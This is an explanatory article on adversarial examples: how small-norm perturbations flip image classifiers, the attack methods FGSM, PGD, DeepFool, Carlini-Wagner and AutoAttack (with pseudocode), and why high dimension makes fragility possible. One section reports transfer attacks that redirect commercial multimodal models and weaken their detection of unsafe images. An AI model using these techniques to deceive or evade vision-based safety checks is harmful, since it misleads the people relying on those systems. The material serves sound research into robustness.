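# Small-norm adversarial inputs: why tiny changes flip classifiers, and what that means for judging internal signals by their size

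## What adversarial examples are and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and that a machine-learning classifier then labels wrongly. Most of the research concerns photographs. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture that an image classifier labels correctly changes the label, although the two pictures look identical side by side. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. The weakness surprised people most in neural networks for images, because those networks otherwise do so well on pictures outside their training data.

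It surprised them because most people expect a tiny change to have a tiny effect. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often rely on the same expectation when they dismiss a vector, such as an approximation error or the output of one component, as negligible because its length is small. Images are useful for examining this reasoning because we can both compute the size of a change and look at it.

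### From pixels to logits

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

The classifier is a function f that turns a list x of d numbers into C scores, called logits, one for each class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public ranking of attack-resistant models. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A further step usually converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

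Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a logit of 6.1 for "cat", 4.3 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, is 1.8. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 numbers, to the image. The label flips once δ closes that gap by lowering the cat logit, raising the dog logit or both. How large δ must be to do this depends on the network.

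### Two ways to measure a perturbation

A norm assigns a vector a single size. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that a limit on the L∞ norm caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them. The L2 norm can stay small when many pixels change a little. Some work uses other norms, such as L0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each changed, or L1, which adds up the absolute changes.

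The budget ε is the largest norm a perturbation may have. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set it at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they use 4/255 in L∞. They took these thresholds from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. The denominator is 255 because image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a stored value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

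If every one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes by exactly 8/255, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is 8/255, or about 0.031. Its L2 norm is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) gives the average L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image as 7,381 when values run from 0 to 255, which is about 28.9 when they run from 0 to 1. The perturbation's L2 norm is about 6% of that. The same arithmetic for a few other changes shows how much the two norms can differ.

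| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Share of average image length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.1% |
| All 3,072 numbers change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 6.0% |
| All 3,072 numbers change by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| One number changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7% |

The first two changes have the same L∞ norm, but the L2 norm of one is 55 times that of the other. The last two have the same L2 norm, although the single large change is 16 times the usual L∞ budget. For an input with d entries, the L2 norm lies between the L∞ norm and √d times the L∞ norm, which is a wide range when d is in the thousands.

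Dimension also matters when comparing datasets. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 allowance per number, gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, three and a half times the CIFAR-10 figure. But that is only 3% of the average length of an ImageNet picture, which is about 197 on the 0-to-1 scale according to Hirano and Takemoto's figures. An L2 norm therefore means little unless we know how long the vectors usually are.

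Even the relative size of a perturbation depends on the point from which the image's length is measured. The length of an image is its distance from an all-black picture, and much of that distance is overall brightness, which most images share. Subtracting the average colour of the dataset first reduces the typical length from about 29 to about 14. The same perturbation of 1.74 is then an eighth of the image's length instead of a seventeenth, so it no longer sounds negligible, though both figures are correct.

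These budgets are upper limits, and much smaller changes are usually enough to flip an ordinary network's label. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the smallest changes found that flipped the label of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.006 in L∞, about one and a half brightness steps. A separate search for the smallest changes in L2 gave an average of 0.21, under 1% of a typical image's length. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reported the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, which was 2 to 3% for two small CIFAR-10 networks and only 0.2 to 0.3% for two ImageNet networks of the time. The relative size needed to flip a label therefore varied tenfold between networks, so there is no fixed percentage below which a change is safe.

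A norm is also only a rough measure of what people notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, grants that neither L2 nor L∞ models human perception perfectly, but defends them because they are explicit. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values, some by a lot, so the change has a large norm even though nobody would notice it. The usual perturbation budgets still work because a change with a small enough norm generally leaves the picture looking the same.

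### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so it is a worst-case measure. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) is one of the allowed perturbations.

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and infeasible at scale in practice. Since researchers can't check every perturbation, they run attacks, which are search procedures that look for a δ that makes the classifier wrong. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack breaks 30 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. It may be lower, because a better attack might break more. Mathematical guarantees provide a lower bound, though it is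 often far too low.

The problem is still unsolved by this measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 RobustBench models trained on attacked images with the best ordinary classifiers. In data running to 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. The 98 models at that budget averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. So even networks built to withstand changes of this size get about half of the attacked images wrong on average, and their resistance comes with extra mistakes on clean images.

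### The discovery

The idea of fooling a classifier with a few well-chosen edits is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues showed that year, and Lowd and Meek soon after, that a few changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli object to the common practice of dating the field from the work on deep networks, but two papers from 2013 gave it its present form.

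Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, turned evasion into a general optimisation problem. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack got a "3" classified as a "7". Their main test was against a detector of malicious PDF files that used counts of about 100 keywords. Since removing content might break a file, they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector, and the attack mostly repeated the keyword with the most weight.

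Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade in that test. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the search stalled because it had no slope to follow. When they added a term that drew the sample towards typical harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Size also had a different meaning in this work, where distance represented the attacker's effort and the change did not have to be invisible.

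Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that produced it. For every sample and every network they tried, they found one that was hard to see. They had expected a network that generalises well to be stable under such small changes, since an imperceptible change cannot turn one object into another. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, they made a variety of photographs come out as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two brightness steps.

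Two further results suggest that the finding was not a fluke. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but only reduced accuracy to 51%. The perturbations also partly carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, then gave one the images they had built to fool the other. At their original size, the perturbations caused an error rate of only 5.9%. Scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, they caused 43% errors, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Something about the direction of the change therefore affected both networks, even though they shared no training images.

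Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets scattered densely among normal inputs, but said they did not understand these examples well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) soon gave a simpler explanation, that the main cause is the networks' linearity.

### The same question inside a network

A neural network computes its logits in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, and passes a new list on. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. The second layer takes the first layer's activation as its input, rather than the pixels. We can therefore add a perturbation to an activation just as we would to an image, measure the perturbation's L2 norm, and see how the output changes.

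In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers share a running total. The model keeps one vector for each token, or piece of text, and this vector is the residual stream. Zhao writes the update in simplified form as

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output,

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Every component reads from the stream and adds a vector of its own to it. Later components read the sum.

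To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its output, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Some set the output to zero, and others replace it with its average over many inputs. Both are perturbations. If a component adds the vector c to the stream, setting its output to zero is the same as adding δ = −c, and the norm of that perturbation is the norm of c. Arguing that a component cannot matter much because its output vector is short therefore assumes that a perturbation of that length cannot change the model's behaviour much.

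A claim that a change is small is harder to check for activations inside the network than for an image. Pixel values have a fixed range, and a person can look at the altered picture and confirm that it still shows a cat. Activations have no natural scale, and people can't judge them by looking, so researchers often have to use the norm both to measure the change and to justify calling it small.

To conclude from a small norm that a perturbation's effect is small, one also needs to know how strongly the output responds in the direction of the change, and how much the output must move to matter. The norm alone is not enough, since the CIFAR-10 network's labels flip at an average length of 0.21. The cat picture has a margin of 1.8, so a perturbation of length 0.21 is enough to flip its label if the margin falls by 8.6 per unit of length in that direction. If the margin does not respond to a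 direction, even a perturbation ten times as long has no effect on it. Szegedy and colleagues identified one case in which a small norm does rule out a change of label. If one can limit how much each layer enlarges any change, and the combined limit is small enough, no adversarial example can exist within the budget. They added that a large limit does not show that one exists.

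## How attacks find a small change and how far accuracy falls

Even a small CIFAR-10 image gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, and the gradient shows which way to adjust each one. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and it is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Training computes a gradient for the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for all 3,072 pixel values instead, using one forward and one backward pass through the network.

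### A single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses those slopes once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ loss is the list of slopes, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, whatever its steepness. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value whose slope is −0.003 drops by 8/255, and a neighbour whose slope is 0.2 rises by 8/255. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so the attacker can change every pixel value by the full 8/255. If the loss were exactly linear, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

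In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On that network's input scale, 0.007 is about one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports error rates for whole test sets under much larger changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε was 0.25, which leaves a digit readable but covers it in obvious grey speckle. A linear classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

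### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. Across the full width of the budget the loss curves, so one long step can miss the worst spot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is:

```
δ = random starting point within the budget
repeat T times:
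    g = gradient of the loss at x + δ
    δ = δ + α · sign(g)              # step
    δ = clip(δ, −ε, +ε)              # project back into the budget
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x        # keep valid pixel values
return x + δ
```

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. Later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign. FGSM is a single step from δ = 0 with α = ε. For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

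Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The larger of their ordinarily trained networks classified 95.2% of the clean test images correctly. FGSM cut that to 32.7% and PGD to 3.5%. Since both attacks had the same budget, the further drop of 29 points came entirely from PGD's better search.

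### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD set a maximum perturbation size and search within it for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's loss. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label.

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as if it were linear. It estimates the distance to the boundary between two labels by dividing the margin by its steepest slope, which for the cat picture gives 1.8 / 8.6 = 0.21. DeepFool makes this estimate for every other class and moves the image to the nearest boundary. Because the network is not really linear, the image may not have crossed yet, so DeepFool recomputes the slopes and moves again. With f for the margin, each move is

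x ← x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and the perturbation is the sum of the moves. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, DeepFool's perturbations are shorter than FGSM's at similar success rates. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applied DeepFool to 20 images from each of 825 ImageNet classes. On two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, the average perturbation was about a thousandth of the image's own length. The shortest were around a ten-millionth or less, so those images must have been almost on a boundary to begin with.

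Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combined the two aims into a single quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

The function g is zero or negative exactly when the label is wrong. A common choice is the margin, with negative values set to zero. If c is too small, the search returns a short perturbation that doesn't change the label, and if c is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack therefore tries many values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that changes the label, which is thorough but slow.

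*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) ran these attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 norm of 0.31 and took 23 gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.21 but needed more than 82,000 computations. A refined DeepFool reached 0.09 with 37. The refinement uses the fact that the shortest route to a boundary meets it at a right angle. On a CIFAR-10 network, the original DeepFool's perturbations were far from perpendicular to the boundary, with an average cosine of 0.14, where 1 would be exactly perpendicular. The refined version keeps only the perpendicular part of the perturbation and then searches again, which raised the cosine to 0.72.

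A better attack might lower the median further, but three other attacks reached 0.10 on the same network, which suggests that any further drop would be small. A length of 0.09 is about a twentieth of one percent of the average ImageNet picture's length of 197. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 numbers, it would change each by about 0.06 of a brightness step. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would probably erase most of such a change, because these files store only whole steps. The median therefore measures how near the boundary is, and a practical attack would need a somewhat larger change. The median for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was also 0.09, although CIFAR-10 pictures have only about a seventh of the length of ImageNet pictures.

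### How weak attacks flattered defences, and why AutoAttack became the standard

For years, researchers often judged a network robust because their attack was too weak to find its adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues trained one network on FGSM images as a defence. It then classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% of PGD images. The training had made FGSM's single gradient step ineffective without removing the adversarial examples within the allowed size of change.

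Defensive distillation failed in a related way. This defence trains a second network to copy the softened probabilities of a first one, and it seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the training produces very large logits, which push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero and stalls the attack's search. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the logits directly and succeeded every time.

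Researchers call this gradient masking, and rounding or randomness in a defence can also cause it. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) counts seven defences from a single 2018 conference that failed once attackers worked around masked gradients. The same problem affected diffusion purification, which cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it. It looked robust until 2025, when researchers computed its gradients correctly and its robustness collapsed.

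Even a strong attack can fail on a particular network, so testing with only one attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several attacks on a handwritten-digit network trained to resist them. Carlini and Wagner's method changed the network's classification of only 4.63% of the images, despite using 90,000 gradient computations per image. Two other attacks succeeded on every image, with median L2 changes of 1.26 and 1.37.

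AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) reduces this risk by running four different attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays informative when the logits are huge. The third is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so the inventors of a defence can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, they found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points, as Talluri recounts. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack for its ranking.

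Later comparisons support the choice. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of them found, with 100% for a perfect match. In L∞ on CIFAR-10, one of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 97.5%, FGSM 62.9% and the weakest DeepFool implementation 46.8%. Scores also varied between implementations of the same attack. In L1, the same PGD variant scored 90.9% in its authors' version and about 26% in another library, which by default restarted the search five times and used up its allowed network evaluations.

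AutoAttack's main limitation is that it tests a single perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds mixtures of minimum-norm attacks that trace how accuracy falls as the budget grows. On 13 defended models not used to design them, the largest mixture matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. The gains were small, because AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% in L∞ on a scale like the one in AttackBench. But changing the L2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking, so a model that looks best at one budget may not be best at another.

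### How far undefended classifiers fall

These complications mostly concern defended models. Ordinarily trained classifiers fail under almost any competent attack. The table lists results for several norms. The success rate is the share of images whose predicted class the attack changes.

| Ordinary classifier | Budget | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide network | L∞ 8/255 | accuracy 95.2% → 3.5% (PGD) | Madry and colleagues |
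| CIFAR-10, RobustBench baseline | L2 0.5 | accuracy 94.7% → 0.0% (AutoAttack) | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues |

Guessing at random among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so both attacked networks do worse than chance.

Some attacks work without the gradient, using only the classifier's output scores. They try changes to the image and measure how the scores respond. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), three such attacks changed the predicted class of between 96.7% and 99.5% of images on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with an L2 budget of 5. They needed about 1,300 to 2,300 tries per image on average. That budget is 2.5% of the average image's L2 norm, which is small but far more than the smallest change that works.

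Sparse changes can also flip classifiers. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the L1 norm, which is the total change across all pixel values. With a limit of 4 on CIFAR-10, a PGD-style attack flipped 96% of the images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly. With a limit of 20 on ImageNet, it flipped 89% for a ResNet-50 and 63.5% for a vision transformer, although another attack reached 76% on the transformer. Such attacks tend to change a few pixel values drastically, so Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single value. With a cap of 4/255, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time against the ResNet-50. Under that cap, an attacker could use the full L1 limit by changing 1,275 of the 150,528 values, fewer than 1%, by four brightness steps each. The L2 norm of that change would be only 0.56.

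### One change for many images and many networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), found single perturbations that change the labels of most images, whereas the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image. Their method starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it to δ, and projects the sum back into the budget. It stops once δ changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

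With an L∞ budget of 10/255, the universal perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images on six ImageNet networks. They also transferred between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five. Hirano and Takemoto later built universal perturbations that push images towards a class the attacker chooses.

A perturbation computed on one network can transfer to another, partly because different networks learn some of the same patterns. An attacker can therefore target a network whose workings are secret by computing the perturbation on a substitute network. This works less reliably than using the target's own gradient, so transfer attacks usually need larger perturbations.

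### Altered pictures shown to GPT, Claude and Gemini models

Multimodal models are language models that also accept images. They answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and outsiders can't access the gradients of commercial ones. Transfer attacks get around both obstacles. The attacker chooses a source picture and an unrelated target picture, and perturbs the source until freely available image models represent it much as they represent the target. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how similar the commercial model's description of the altered picture is to its description of the target, and the attack succeeds if the score is high enough.

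Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models this way in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, counting a similarity above 0.5 as success. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77.1% of images on average, even though they computed the perturbations without querying those models. They also tried smaller budgets on six of the models.

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
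| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Average of six models | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The altered pictures also cut the models' average accuracy on specific questions about the source pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. The models became much less likely to recognise unsafe images, too.

These rates depend heavily on the attack. A method from 2025 succeeded on only 2.1% of images across the same ten models. Testing with that method alone would have made the models look nearly immune.

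Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used a different method with 100 pairs of pictures, also at 16/255. Without querying the target model, they succeeded on 93% of images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used the target model's answers to choose which parts of the picture to alter, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. They counted any similarity of at least 0.3 as success, so their rates are not comparable with those of Nie and colleagues. That threshold is loose. Even with the stronger version of the attack, GPT-5's description mentioned at least one of three keywords for the target picture in 91% of cases but all three in only 22%, so the attack usually moved the description towards the target without reproducing the whole scene.

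More reasoning before answering did not reliably protect models from attack. Nie and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent fall in the attack's success rate. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 64% of images without extended thinking and fell only to 60% with it. A plausible explanation is that the perturbation corrupts what the model takes from the image, so further reasoning starts from wrong information.

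Perturbations of this size are sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured changes of up to 8/255 with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Their average score was 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy. The changes were visible on close inspection in a minority of images. More people will notice changes of up to 12/255 or 16/255.

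Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered pictures by about eight brightness steps per number, which gives an L2 norm of about 12 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture. That is 6% of the average ImageNet picture's norm, and more than a hundred times the median of 0.09 that flips an ordinary ResNet-50. But the two attacks have very different tasks. The attacker of the ResNet-50 has the gradient and can use any wrong label, while the attacker of the commercial models has no gradient and needs a description that fits one particular picture.

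## How many tiny changes add up in high dimensions

The smallest perturbations that flip an ordinary ResNet-50 change each pixel value by about 0.06 of a brightness step on average. They work because the network combines the effects of all 150,528 changes. This accumulation is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which combines its inputs in the simplest way.

### The worst change to a weighted sum

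A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get the score w·x. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog", so the score of a correctly classified cat picture is also its margin. Adding a perturbation δ to any picture changes its score by w·δ.

Under an L∞ budget ε, no single term wᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|wᵢ|. An attacker reaches that limit for every term at once by setting each δᵢ to +ε or −ε, with the signs chosen so that all the terms push the score the same way. The largest possible shift is therefore

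ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The shift is ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. Under an L2 budget of ε, it is largest when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as w, which gives ε‖w‖₂.

The norm that measures the weights is called the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual. The dual of L1 is L∞, so an attacker under an L1 limit does best by putting the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin prove the general rule in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. They also prove that the smallest perturbation that overturns a margin has a norm equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

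Take a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 values, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 8/255, or 0.031, moves the score by only 0.0003. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the harmful direction, moves it by

(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If the margin was 0.5, the label flips, although no input value changed by more than 0.031. Even a change of about 0.016 per value, or about four brightness steps, would be enough, because the L1 norm of the weights is 30.72 and 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.016. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.55, so the shortest perturbation that flips the label has a length of about 0.90. The signs of the changes must match the signs of the weights, since changes with random signs would mostly cancel.

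Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the shift is ε·m·d, which grows with the number of inputs d, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

### Deep networks are nearly linear over short distances

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but its output responds almost linearly to a small enough change:

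margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) + ∇margin(x) · δ

For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient of the margin with respect to the input takes the place of a linear classifier's weights, but it differs from image to image. The worst L∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm. The shortest perturbation that flips the label, measured in L2, has a length of about the margin divided by the gradient's L2 norm. DeepFool uses this second estimate.

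The approximation breaks down once δ is large enough to change the gradient. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is exactly linear while the same neurons stay active, but its slopes change when a neuron switches on or off. The approximation is also misleading when a defence masks the gradient.

In practice, the linear approximation works well for very small changes and less well for larger ones. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods for resisting attacks, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness steps. Whichever training method they had used, the average size of the gradient almost perfectly predicted the share of labels that flipped. The linear part of the response therefore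 explains most of the vulnerability at that size. It explains less at 8/255, which is about six times as large. PGD did much more damage there to Madry and colleagues' ordinary network than a single gradient step did, but if the score were linear, one step would have done as much damage as many.

### Whether larger images are more vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it leaves out a change in the weights. Training starts from random weights, and engineers choose their variance in inverse proportion to the number of inputs a neuron has, so that its output keeps the same typical size. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the shift becomes

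ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

Going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values to ImageNet's 150,528 multiplies the shift by 7 instead of 49. The same is true for other norms if the budget allows the same change per pixel value at every image size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds at the start of training, and hardly depends on depth or layout, for fully connected networks, where every neuron receives every output from the previous layer, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at each position in the image. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that the weights average zero, have the standard variance and are uncorrelated. It does not strictly cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, though the same reasoning should apply to them.

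Training breaks these assumptions, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks on each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on the size, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on adversarial images made with PGD reduced this growth. When this training was strong enough, it removed the growth, but accuracy began to fall.

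### Why more inputs are not enough

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the linear argument considers only how the shift w·δ grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score w·x that the shift has to overturn also grows, and the ratio between the two stays constant.

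They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side. They trained one on 28 by 28 pixel images and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of digits. To raise that to 99%, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, either perturbation changes each pixel by about 0.16, although the large images have fifty times as many pixels.

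Another test used a 10,000-input problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too.

The objection is right about linearity and dimension: neither makes a classifier fragile by itself. But it does not contradict the square-root result, because the two arguments make different assumptions about how well the weights match the picture. For a linear score without a constant term, the shortest flipping perturbation, as a share of the picture's length, is

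‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = |w·x| / (‖w‖₂ ‖x‖₂)

The right-hand side is the size of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the picture. In the black-and-white problem, with mid-grey counted as zero, this cosine is about 0.87, so the attacker has to change most of the picture. Weights unrelated to the picture have a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.018 for 3,072 inputs. In the worked example, a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 14 after subtracting the average colour, and perfectly matching weights would give it a score of 7.8, far too large for a shift of 0.96 to reverse. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.064. High dimension makes fragility possible because it allows very small cosines, but whether a classifier is fragile depends on how well its weights match the pictures.

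Tanay and Griffin also explain how an accurate classifier can end up with a small cosine. If the pictures hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt far towards that direction without changing many labels, but the tilt brings it much closer to all the pictures. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. They traced strong tilting in linear classifiers to overfitting, and found that more regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that training on attacked images removes the tilt.

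*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) proves a similar result for two-layer networks trained on data that vary in only some of the available directions. Standard training leaves the network with large gradients in the remaining directions, so small perturbations there flip the label. Starting from smaller weights or adding L2 regularisation makes the network more robust to these perturbations.

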